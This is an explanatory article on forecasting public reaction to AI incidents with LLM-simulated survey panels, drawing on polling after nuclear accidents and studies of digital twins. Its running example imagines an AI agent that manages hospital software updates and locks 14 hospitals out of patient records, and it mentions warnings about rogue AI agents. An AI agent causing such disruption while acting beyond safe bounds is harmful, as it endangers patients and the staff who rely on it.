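# Forecasting public reaction to a new AI incident with LLM-simulated survey panels

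## What a simulated survey panel is and what it has not read

A simulated survey panel is a set of answers that a language model produces when asked to respond to a survey as many different people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn statistical patterns from a large body of text and use them to continue whatever text they receive. If the text describes a retired teacher in Arizona and ends with a question about taxes, the model continues it with an answer that such a person might give. A few thousand descriptions yield a few thousand answers, and the totals look like opinion poll results. Researchers call this practice silicon sampling.

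Much of the interest in simulated panels comes from their speed and low cost. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, puts the cost of a four-week human survey at $20,000. A government or an AI company that wants to know how people will react to a serious AI failure may not have four weeks, and no survey can record a reaction to a failure that hasn't happened yet. A simulated panel can produce an answer at any time, but that answer comes from text that people wrote before the failure.

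### From a description to a percentage

Each simulated respondent, meaning one member of the panel, begins as a written description. Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, shows a real prompt (the text that a user gives a model) from a study of eating habits. It tells the model that it is taking part in a dietary survey, inserts a demographic profile, and asks for a full list of the past day's food and drink. The model's list opened with 77 grams of sweet tea with lemon and 150 grams of grilled chicken breast. Opinion questions follow the same pattern. An invented one might read:

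> You are taking part in a national opinion survey. You are a 58-year-old woman living in Ohio. You finished high school, work as a pharmacy technician, go to church about once a month and usually vote Republican. How much do you trust technology companies to test their AI products properly before releasing them? Reply with one letter. A: a great deal. B: a fair amount. C: not much. D: not at all. E: not sure.

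The model computes a probability for every possible continuation, then returns a letter, say C. For this respondent the probabilities (also invented) might be 4% for A, 22% for B, 49% for C, 21% for D and 4% for E. A researcher can draw one letter at random using those probabilities, as if one person had answered, or record the probabilities themselves if the software exposes them. Always taking the most likely letter would be a mistake, because every simulated respondent with this profile would then answer C, even though its probability is only 49%. Real people who match on every line of a profile still differ a good deal. Gligorić's example is a group of non-Hispanic white women aged 66 to 70, of similar weight and not on a special diet, whose intake on the day of the survey ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kilocalories.

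Pooling comes last. Each respondent *i* gets a weight *w* equal to the share of the population that the description stands for, and the topline, the share of the whole population that gives an answer, is the weighted sum:

$$\text{topline} = \sum_i w_i \; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{description}_i)$$

Suppose the model predicts 70% distrust of the companies for descriptions that fit 40% of adults, and 50% distrust for descriptions that fit the other 60%. The topline is then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%.

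Commercial versions add more information to each description. *AI polls are fake polls* (2026), an article in Nate Silver's newsletter Silver Bulletin, describes two. The company Aaru gives each simulated respondent the news that person would probably see. Electric Twin adds its customers' data about the audience they want to simulate, puts each question to several models in several wordings, and averages the results. A digital twin replaces the demographic sketch with one real person's earlier survey answers or interview.

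### The first silicon samples

The name and the basic method come from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which the journal *Political Analysis* published in 2023. The team, at Brigham Young University, used GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. They wrote a short first-person backstory ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and, without adding instructions, left the last sentence unfinished for the model to complete. To simulate a vote, they ended the backstory with "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability of each candidate's name. In another study, which cost $29 in model fees, they had GPT-3 list four words for Democrats and four for Republicans, and hired 2,873 people to judge these lists alongside human ones. The judges thought that a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

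Argyle and colleagues knew that people who write on the internet are a poor sample of people who vote. For a vote V and a backstory B, a model combines how people with that backstory vote, P(V | B), with how often the backstory appears in its training text, P(B). The second quantity is wrong for any real electorate, so they replaced it with backstories taken from participants in the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of US voters. If the model has P(V | B) about right, the pooled result should be about right too.

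The same passage of the paper raises a second worry, that the training text is a snapshot from one moment. Reweighting does not correct for this, and the problem matters more for incidents than it did for elections. A catastrophic AI failure barely changes the country's mix of ages, faiths and party loyalties, but it does change how people in each group answer. That is P(V | B), which the method takes from the model without checking.

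### Training cutoffs, and news in the prompt

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, and ordinary use doesn't change them. If an incident happens a month after the cutoff, the model has no news reports, senators' statements or angry posts about it to draw on, unless someone supplies text in the prompt or connects the model to a search engine. Without that information, it may still produce a confident estimate of what percentage of people hold a given view of the incident.

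Putting a description of the incident into the prompt, or letting the model search for one, helps with facts. A panel that receives a paragraph about a blackout caused by an AI agent will at least give answers about that blackout. But the paragraph only reports what happened, while the forecast concerns how, for example, a 58-year-old churchgoer in Ohio will respond to it. To predict her response, the model still depends on associations from older text about how people like her have talked about power companies, technology firms, and earlier accidents.

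Search creates a different problem because its results change over time. In the first hours after an incident, it may return only the facts. After a few days it returns commentary and politicians' statements, and eventually a poll. A panel that finds the poll can copy its numbers instead of forecasting them. This is called leakage, meaning that the model knows the outcome it is supposed to predict, and a test that allows it will make the method look better than it is.

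A digital twin can be out of date because of its interview as well as its model's training cutoff. The model may be recent while the interview is a year old, and the real person may have changed their mind since. The survey firm Verian warns that training data misses short-term trends, local issues and offline influences, and gives this as a reason synthetic samples do badly in election research. Silver, in a comment within *AI polls are fake polls*, makes the narrower point that a model may estimate quite well what a hard-to-reach group of voters thinks, but will still miss a change of opinion within that group if nobody has contacted its members.

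### Three ways for something to be new

"The model had never seen this before" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for simulated panels is much stronger for some than for others.

Most often it means *a new question on a familiar matter*. Nobody has asked, in exactly these words, whether news sites should label articles that an AI wrote, but plenty of people have written about AI, news and labels, so the model has to recover opinions that already exist. The 2020 election test in *Out of One, Many* is an example. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the vote, but Trump had already been president for almost three years, and party loyalty largely predicts how Americans vote for president. GPT-3's answers tracked individual voters in 2020 as closely as in 2012 and 2016. Its overall vote share was less accurate, with Trump at 47% in the simulated panel and 41% among the human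 participants, the widest miss of the three elections. Among pure independents, the simulated and real votes agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues took the 2020 result as a hint that the method could reach past its training text, but the hint applies only to new questions on familiar matters, and results are uneven even there. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns at Verasight, a polling firm that sells access to human panels, came within about two points of a real poll on approval of Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or lower-profile questions.

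*A new event on a familiar issue* is harder to forecast. An example would be another chatbot giving a teenager dangerous medical advice after several such cases have made the news. The training text contains the earlier cases and the reactions to them, so the model has relevant evidence to use. But it now has to estimate a shift, the change in an answer that the event causes, and a model can accurately estimate where opinion stood last spring and still misjudge how far one more case will move it.

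The hardest case is *an event that changes the issue's politics*. Suppose the AI-caused blackout hits mostly rural counties, governors who had fought every AI regulation begin to demand one, and their opponents, who had wanted regulation, defend the utility because it is publicly owned. Party identity would still predict people's answers, but in a different direction. A panel based on older text would then be systematically wrong, and the more faithfully it had learned the old pattern, the worse it would do. Another difficulty in such cases is the "average persona effect" that Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, describes in an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026). He says that language models imitate average behaviour well but outliers badly, and that outliers are often the people who influence others and move political opinion.

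In terms of the earlier formula, a new question is another measurement of the same link between kinds of people and their opinions. A new event changes the answers but roughly preserves the differences between groups, while an event that changes the politics rearranges those differences. So a panel could pass hundreds of tests on new questions and still give no reason to trust it after a novel incident, meaning an AI failure or misuse that differs in kind from those in the model's training data. Such an incident is always a new event and may well change the politics, but nobody knows beforehand whether it will.

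### Who sells it, who tests it, who refuses

The business is growing quickly regardless. Aaru has reached a valuation of $1 billion, according to *AI polls are fake polls*, and mostly talks about corporate clients such as EY and McDonald's. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) reports that Simile, which Stanford researchers founded, raised $100 million in February, and that the survey-software firm Qualtrics now lets clients mix human and synthetic panels. Gizmodo reports that the pharmacy chain CVS is about to expand its roster of Simile's simulated people to 100,000 to ask them about store layouts and new products. Ipsos is building digital-twin panels with a Stanford laboratory. YouGov sells digital twins of its own panel members and has real members check the output. The company also warns that such tools cannot reliably track shifts in public opinion, which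 an incident forecast has to predict.

Simulated opinion has already been mistaken for real opinion. In March 2026, Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026) called Aaru's simulation a "poll" and claimed that, unlike traditional polling, the approach is not subject to bias. That claim is hard to believe, because every answer the method produces depends on what people happened to write online. The news site Axios reported the findings as the views of American adults and later had to add a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm, as Tangermann recounts in *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*.

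Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, describe a partnership with Simile in which about 1,000 members of Gallup's randomly recruited panel sat for in-depth interviews, starting in autumn 2025. Simile uses the interviews to build simulated twins of the panel members, and Gallup compares the twins' answers with those of real panel members. Gallup will not use simulated answers for its published population estimates. Two of the tests it lists concern novelty. One measures how much accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics, and the other measures how quickly it falls as the world changes if nobody updates the twins. The second test is closer to the problem of forecasting reactions to an incident, but an average over ordinary months could hide a sharp drop in accuracy during the week of an incident.

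Pew Research Center does not use AI "to create or model synthetic public opinion", according to *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026). In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, gives the scientific reason that simulations stereotype groups and understate disagreement. She also objects that polls exist to give people a voice and a simulation leaves them out, which would be true however accurate simulations became. Pew has still run its own experiments to learn about the method, and *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) concludes that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly. FiftyPlusOne, which averages polls, excludes synthetic ones.

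The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, has mostly dealt with terminology. AAPOR's *Code of Ethics* (2026) defines respondents as human beings and treats AI-generated responses separately. A March draft, AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), went further and would have barred the words "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data. AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026) accepts simulated answers for testing a questionnaire for faults before people see it, but considers it riskier to use them to fill gaps in human data and riskiest to use them to replace people entirely. It also warns against inferring changes over time without strong evidence to constrain the model, which is what a panel does when it forecasts the reaction to an incident.

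### A forecast of a measurement

Much of this dispute depends on the distinction between measurement and forecasting, which Recht (2026) draws in *Frontiers in Making up People* for a graduate seminar on forecasting. A measurement must correspond to something that exists and can be quantified, whereas a forecast predicts a number that is not yet available, using any model that predicts it well. For example, some experts predict elections from economic growth and presidential approval, without speaking to voters. Recht cannot see why anyone thinks silicon sampling is a good idea, but grants that language models are excellent at prediction and says the academic dispute is about measurement.

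Kennedy's point about giving people a voice is a strong objection to using simulated panels to measure opinion. It has little force against using them to forecast opinion, because a forecast doesn't claim that anyone has spoken. A forecast should be criticized if it is wrong or no better than a cheaper method. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* makes this kind of criticism, reporting that in 14 races the synthetic numbers missed by more than the polling averages did.

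Predicting the public's reaction to an AI incident is a forecast, but it has no outcome as definite as an election's ballot count. For public anger about a blackout, the nearest thing to an outcome is the result of a later poll of real people. Recht thinks this sort of quantity is much less real than a ballot count, and it does depend on who asks, when, and in which words. The panel is therefore predicting a measurement, and its prediction can't be right or wrong until someone specifies the question and the date.

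## Defining the forecast and starting from past reactions

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. Suppose that a hospital company in the Midwest lets one manage its software updates, and the agent locks staff at 14 hospitals out of patient records for two days. Ambulances go to other hospitals, and surgeons postpone operations. When staff regain access, nobody knows yet whether a patient died because of the outage. This fictional incident will be the running example.

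A forecast that "the public will be alarmed" has neither a question nor a date, so nobody can score it. A better forecast predicts the answers to a question that a pollster asked shortly before the incident and will probably ask again. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, has a suitable question about the pace of AI development. In its survey of 2,140 US adults on September 24–28, 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% answered "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

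### A question that a later poll can settle

In the running example, the forecast is the percentage of US adults, including those who never vote, who will choose "too fast" in AP-NORC's first poll to begin interviewing at least two weeks after the outage. A second forecast gives the same percentage six months after the outage. The answer options must be the same as in September.

Small changes in a question can move the result by more than an incident would. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans said in early May that AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, in answer to what YouGov calls a similar question, 65% said it was advancing too quickly. If the hospital outage had fallen between those two polls, a careless analyst could have concluded that it calmed people down. The answer options matter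 too. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put "too quickly" at 63%, "not sure" at 16% and "at about the right pace" at 19%. AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of its sample, so nearly everyone who might have told Pew "not sure" had to pick one of those three.

Nuclear power is the most extreme case. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls from the months after that 1979 accident. Across twelve questions that linked new plants to safety, opposition varied by 40 percentage points depending on how much the wording assured respondents of safety.

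A forecaster must also say whether the target is the topline, the shift, the subgroup gap or the duration. The topline is a level, and its no-change baseline is the last poll before the incident, here 64%. A simulated panel might answer 80% "too fast" without news of the outage and 86% with it. That level would be far too high, but the 6-point shift could be exactly right. Subgroup gaps are hard to compare across polls. Labow reports 76% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans, a gap of 22 points, while YouGov's late-May poll has 71% and 66%, a gap of 5. The polls were four months apart and worded differently, so comparing them can't establish whether the parties' views diverged. Duration is how long a shift lasts, which the companion forecast measures as the part of the shift that remains after six months.

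Sampling error limits how precisely a forecast can be scored. The AP-NORC poll has a margin of error of plus or minus 2.9 points. The difference between it and a second poll of the same size would have a margin of about √2 × 2.9, or 4.1 points. A result of 67% would therefore be consistent with the outage having no effect, and also with a forecast of 70%.

### Before the incident, or hours after it

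A health ministry writing emergency plans wants the forecast before anything has happened. The forecast therefore has to be conditional, estimating for example how much opinion would move if an AI agent disabled a hospital network for two days. The forecaster must average over many versions of the event, from no deaths to a dozen, so the range should be wide. Most such forecasts are never scored, because most of the imagined incidents never occur, and those that do won't match the description exactly.

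Within hours of a real outage, the forecaster knows where it happened, how long it lasted and what the hospital company first said, and can name the poll that serves as the baseline. The forecaster doesn't yet know what will happen later. After the Three Mile Island accident, support for new nuclear plants had largely recovered by August 1979, then fell again when a presidential commission published its report in late October. The pollster Harris found more opponents than supporters twice that autumn. Someone forecasting on the night of the accident could not have known when the commission's report would come out.

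The forecaster also has to time-stamp an early forecast and save it before any pollster publishes a reading taken after the incident. Otherwise, poll results can leak into the forecast and make its score worthless.

### Where a national shift comes from

It helps to break the national shift into pieces that a forecaster can estimate one at a time:

$$\text{national shift} = \sum_g w_g \,(h_g \times e_g + c_g)$$

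Here *g* indexes groups of people, *w* is a group's share of the population, and *h* is the share of the group who hear of the event. Learning of the event changes those people's answers by *e* on average. Later elite cues (signals from politicians, companies, experts and news outlets about what to think of the event) change the whole group's average answer by a further *c*.

The figures below are invented, apart from the idea that Republicans have more room to move because fewer of them already answer "too fast".

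| Group | Share of adults | Hear of the outage | Effect of learning of it | Effect of elite cues | Shift in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 45% | 80% | +5 | +1 | +5.0 |
| Republicans | 43% | 80% | +8 | −4 | +2.4 |
| Everyone else | 12% | 50% | +6 | 0 | +3.0 |

Weighted by population, these shifts add up to 3.6 points, which would raise the topline from 64% to just under 68%. Without the elite cues, they would add up to 4.9 points, so the cues lower the topline by little more than a point, well within the sampling error. The cues have a much larger effect on the party gap. News of the outage alone would narrow the gap from 22 points to about 20, but with the cues it would widen to about 25. A forecaster who ignored the cues could get the topline about right and still wrongly predict that the gap would narrow.

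Text from before the incident can partly predict what share of people will hear about it. Population shares can come from census figures, without a language model. Ipsos found in April 2011 that 95% of people across 24 countries had seen, read or heard of the damage at Fukushima. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* reports that after Three Mile Island, 97% of the French knew of the accident, though it happened on another continent. But a two-day hospital outage is a smaller story than a meltdown, and older text can't show what else will be in the news that week. Even after Three Mile Island, a poll in the Rocky Mountain states found that 21% of people called themselves "basically uninformed" about it.

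Older text ought to help most with forecasting the effect of learning of the event, because it contains decades of people's reactions to technical failures. It helps less if the incident is novel, especially if people disagree about what kind of incident it is. Some will blame the outage on AI and others on a badly run hospital company. For elite cues, older text contains only politicians' past positions.

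A simulated respondent who reads a vignette, a short description of the incident, has heard of it. The panel therefore estimates *e*, and the forecaster still has to multiply *e* by *h*. If learning of the outage moves people by 6 points and 60% of adults learn of it, the topline moves by 3.6 points.

### Three nuclear accidents

Before consulting a panel, a forecaster can look up how much public opinion moved after earlier accidents. Nuclear power has the best polling record, because pollsters were already asking about it when three reactors failed.

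A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979, with no apparent damage to anyone's health. Harris had been asking Americans whether they favored building more nuclear plants. Resources reports that supporters led by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point shortly after it. The lead recovered to 19 points in August and was 12 in January 1980. Because one person in a hundred switching sides changes the lead by 2 points, a fall of 25 points means that about 12 or 13 adults in a hundred moved. By January, the opponents' net gain was 7 in a hundred. Answers to another Harris question changed little, with the share calling nuclear plants "not so safe" only 2 points higher after the accident than in October 1978.

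The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 was much worse, and its radioactive fallout reached people in Europe directly. *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) reports that opposition to nuclear power rose by about 30 points in Finland, Yugoslavia and Greece, by 12 in France, and by 6 in the United States, where it had been 43%. *Public responses to Chernobyl* (Renn) reports that the share of people in Britain who wanted no more nuclear stations, or wanted the existing ones closed, rose from 53% in March, before the accident, to 75% in May.

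American poll results after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 differed depending on when people were asked. SEJ's *Public Support for Nuclear Power Falls Amid Japan Crisis*, an extract from a USA Today report, says support for more nuclear power fell from 47% the previous October to 39%. But Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012) found 57% in favor of nuclear energy a year later, the same share as days before the accident.

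Opinion moved much further in other countries. GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011) reports that between 2005 and the summer of 2011, opposition to building new reactors rose from 73% to 90% in Germany and from 51% to 82% in Mexico. GlobeScan describes the United States as an exception because support for new plants held steady, at 40% and then 39%. But the share of Americans who wanted to keep existing plants and build no more rose from 29% to 44%, while the share who wanted every plant closed fell from 20% to 14%. If the two groups are combined, as GlobeScan does for Germany, US opposition to new plants rose 9 points, from 49% to 58%. A forecast of "no change" would therefore have been right about support but badly wrong about opposition.

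**Why countries differed.** Hohenemser and Renn found that opinion moved further where the radiation dose was higher, and took this as a sign that the public had reacted fairly rationally. Greece fits less well, since Renn counts it among the less affected countries but opinion there changed dramatically. Renn attributes this to many Greeks having no settled view. He argues that people already committed to supporting nuclear power dismiss bad news, while uncommitted people use it to pick a side. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, tested physical explanations such as distance from the accident on opinion data from more than 23 countries. These explained little, apart from how much a country relied on nuclear power. A country's reaction to earlier accidents, along with its long-run acceptance of nuclear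 power, explained more.

If Renn and Bauer are right, public opinion before an incident affects the reaction at least as much as the damage does. This is encouraging for simulated panels, because LLMs absorb prior opinion from text. It also suggests that any lasting shift in US opinion on AI would be modest, since most people there have already chosen a side. The 16% who answered "not sure" in Pew's survey are probably the most likely to shift, but AP-NORC's format makes them hard to identify.

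**How fast reactions faded.** Poortinga (2014), in *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power*, describes two rival views in the literature, that opinion quickly returns to normal after an accident and that accidents change it for the long term. The American figures after Fukushima support the first view, but most others don't. A year after Chernobyl, opposition had not returned to its earlier level in any country that Hohenemser and Renn examined, and in Yugoslavia it was still 24 points higher. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989), a Dutch study, is especially useful because it questioned the same citizens two months before the accident and three times after it. It reports that attitudes turned against nuclear power after one month, partly recovered after six, and were at their most antinuclear after nineteen. The reaction also grew in Japan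 after Fukushima. Pew Research Center (2012) found that by 2012, 70% wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, far more than in the weeks after the meltdown.

The largest survey after Fukushima, Gallup International's *Global Snap Poll on Tsunami in Japan* (2011), asked people in 47 countries what they thought of nuclear power now and what they had thought before the earthquake. Support fell from 57% to 49% and opposition rose from 32% to 43%, according to figures published in the magazine Together. The "before" figures deserve little trust because they are recollections. Bauer and colleagues compared them with polls from before the accident and found that people overestimate how far their views have moved. In the Dutch study, the change people reported was only weakly related to the change the researchers observed. The same problem may explain why 42% of Americans said Three Mile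 Island had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, a figure from HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, when answers to the Harris question moved by only 12 or 13 points. Some of the 42% had surely been opponents all along. Anyone running a simulated panel should therefore never ask "Would this incident change your mind?" It's safer to ask the panel the AP-NORC question twice, once with the news and once without.

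### A first number for the outage

These shifts need one adjustment before they are applied to AI, because 64% of adults already answer "too fast" and only 36% can still move in that direction. Before Chernobyl, by contrast, only 43% of Americans opposed nuclear power. A simple correction is to calculate what fraction of the people who were not yet opposed became opposed, and apply that fraction to the 36%. Before Three Mile Island, Harris found two supporters for every opponent in October 1978. Combined with a 26-point lead for supporters, that ratio implies roughly 52% for and 26% against, which leaves 74% not yet opposed.

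| Case | Not yet opposed | Moved | Fraction that moved | Same fraction of the 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, weeks after Three Mile Island | 74% | 12.5 points | 17% | 6 points |
| US, five months after | 74% | 3.5 points | 5% | 2 points |
| US, nine months after | 74% | 7 points | 9% | 3 points |
| US, after Chernobyl | 57% | 6 points | 11% | 4 points |
| Britain, a month after Chernobyl | 47% | 22 points | 47% | 17 points |
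| Yugoslavia, three months after Chernobyl | 58% | 36 points | 62% | 22 points |

Three Mile Island is the closest match to the hospital outage because it was a domestic accident that frightened people but did no clear physical harm. The forecast based on it is a shift of about 6 points two weeks after the outage, for a topline of 70%, and a shift of 2 or 3 points after six months. A reasonable range for the early shift is zero to about 12 points. The British and Yugoslav rows come from places where fallout was landing, so they would become relevant only if the outage spread to hospitals everywhere.

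This estimate is crude, because people dread radiation in a way they may not dread a software update, and "developing too fast" is a complaint about pace, which someone could accept or reject without any view on hospitals. But it is free and doesn't involve a language model, so a simulated panel should beat both it and the no-change baseline before anyone pays for one.

### What AI opinion did in 2025 and 2026

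Polls on AI provide a second check if each comparison uses the same pollster and the same question. For example, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% of respondents thought AI does more harm than good, while Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that 55% did. But Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did, and it asked about society, while Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives.

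| Repeated question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in education | 54% (April 2025) | 64% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will mean fewer jobs | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Gallup: more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Gallup: AI will reduce US jobs within ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |

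Opinion of AI soured between 2025 and early 2026 on both pollsters' questions. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites YouGov polling in which negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. The Gallup trend depends on the starting year, though. It shows a sharp turn against AI when measured from 2025 but no such turn when measured from 2023.

Most of the new critics in Quinnipiac's polls seem to have come from people who previously had no opinion. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of critics rose 11 points, while the share with no opinion fell 7 points, from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good than harm fell only 4. Renn's account of nuclear power would predict that most of the change comes from uncommitted people. If this pattern holds, fewer of them will be left to change their views after later incidents.

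The rise then stopped. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, followed warnings about rogue AI agents that had set off a public debate over safety. It found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, two points lower than in March and not a statistically significant change. The comparison is limited because people were reacting to warnings rather than an outage, and rogue agents had not yet disrupted many people's daily lives. Still, this is the nearest thing in the AI record to a test of how alarming news affects answers to a repeated question, and it favors the lower half of the range from zero to 12.

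### Separating the reaction from the drift

None of the table's changes is a reaction to an event, and the same doubt hangs over any comparison of a poll before an incident with a poll after it. The difference between two polls mixes several things:

$$\text{difference} = \text{shift} + \text{drift} + \text{other events} + \text{changes in who answers} + \text{sampling error}$$

If the hospital outage happened in March 2027 and AP-NORC repeated its question in April, almost seven months would have passed since its September baseline. At the pace Quinnipiac recorded between April 2025 and March 2026, about one point a month, drift alone would raise the result by nearly 7 points, more than the whole starting estimate. At the pace recorded between March and September 2026, drift would leave the result unchanged or lower it slightly. An observed rise of 7 points could therefore mean a strong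 reaction or no reaction.

The nuclear record has the same problem. Opposition was already growing before Three Mile Island, and Bauer and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the accident reinforced an existing trend. In October 1978, Harris found that people opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community by 56% to 35%, a sharp reversal of its earlier results. In another poll shortly after the accident, answers to the same question had hardly changed. An analyst whose last poll before the accident was from 1976 would have wrongly attributed the reversal to the accident. GlobeScan's six-year gap between polls around Fukushima could lead to the same mistake. So could the CBS poll in Ramana (2011), where approval of new US reactors drops from 57% to 43%, because the 57% dates from 2008.

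A survey already under way when the event occurs avoids much of this problem. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) sets out the method, which researchers had used in various forms since the late 1960s. Researchers compare the average answer of people interviewed in the days before the event with the average of those interviewed in the days after. Both groups answer the same questions for the same pollster within a few weeks, so there is little time for drift. The paper's example is the January 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, which occurred while the European Social Survey was interviewing people in France.

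The subtraction gives the effect of the event only under two assumptions. The first, called excludability, is that the interview date affects answers only through the event. The 2016 truck attack in Nice fell on Bastille Day, so a change in French political attitudes that week might come from the attack or from the holiday. The second, temporal ignorability, is that the people interviewed late resemble the people interviewed early. They often differ, because interviewers first reach people who are at home, such as the retired and unemployed. In 18 of 21 countries in the European Social Survey, the people who took more attempts to reach gave their interviews significantly later. Researchers can adjust for age, education and region, but adjusting for party loyalty is risky if the event itself made some people abandon their party.

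The method measures more than one part of the decomposition at once. Some people interviewed after the outage will not have heard of it, so in the first days the difference is close to *h* × *e*, the effect of learning about the outage multiplied by the share of people who have heard of it. As the days pass, the hospital company apologizes, a senator demands hearings, and the difference begins to include *c* as well. Muñoz and colleagues call these reactions collateral events, and warn that the result may not apply to a similar event with different collateral events. Comparing a narrow window of days with a wide one gives some idea of how much the reactions added, though the narrow window contains fewer interviews.

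The number of interviews limits how small a shift in opinion a poll can detect. AP-NORC's September poll ran for five days. If the outage had struck halfway through, each half would include about 1,070 people, and the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of nearly 6 points. A true shift of 6 points would pass the usual test of statistical significance only about half the time.

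False alarms are common as well. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* describes more than 45 million placebo tests, where there was no real effect to find, on surveys from 40 countries between 2002 and 2024. Standard methods reported an effect at more than twice the expected 5% rate, mainly because the mix of respondents changed during fieldwork and because opinion was already moving. The paper proposes adjusting for the false-positive rate of the particular country, survey and question. For the hospital outage, an analyst could split the pollster's earlier surveys at arbitrary dates and count how often a 6-point jump appears when nothing has happened.

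## Building the panel

The forecast for the hospital outage, based on the nuclear accidents and made without a language model, was about 6 points. Researchers can build a panel to improve on that forecast in several ways. The methods differ in how much researchers tell the model about each respondent and whether they train it further on survey data.

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on ordinary questions, in periods when nothing like the outage had happened. The results still matter, because a panel should roughly reproduce who thinks what before anyone uses it to forecast who will change their mind.

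### Demographic descriptions

A researcher can write a demographic description with almost no effort for any kind of person, including people who rarely answer surveys. But facts such as age, education and party reveal little about an individual's opinions.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults, and an AI voice interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours. The participants then completed surveys and experiments, and answered the same questions again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of American attitudes. The researchers withheld the person's answer to the question being predicted.

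| Information about the person | Answers predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| None (everyone gets the sample's most common answer) | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations based on demographic facts were only about one point more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. People repeated their own answers less than 80% of the time, so researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by that rate. The best simulation in the table scores 92% on this scale, but giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%.

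Errors about individuals matter less for a topline result if they cancel out, but in this study they didn't fully cancel. With demographic descriptions, the simulated average differed from the real one by 0.31 standard deviations across the survey questions (a standard deviation measures how spread out answers are). Adding interviews and survey answers roughly halved this error, to 0.16.

### Twins built from survey answers

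Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building digital twins, holds the answers of 2,058 Americans to about 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins built from it reached 71.7% accuracy on average, or 87.7% of the human retest level. They reproduced about half of the behavioral effects that researchers checked.

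Those checks relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been covered in the models' training data. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and misinformation, and put the same questions to their twins. They scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a 1-to-7 scale and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of six steps and scores 0.833.

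The twins averaged 0.748. Simulated respondents with only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, the model without any description 0.734, and random answers 0.629. Hundreds of extra answers per person raised the average by only 0.002.

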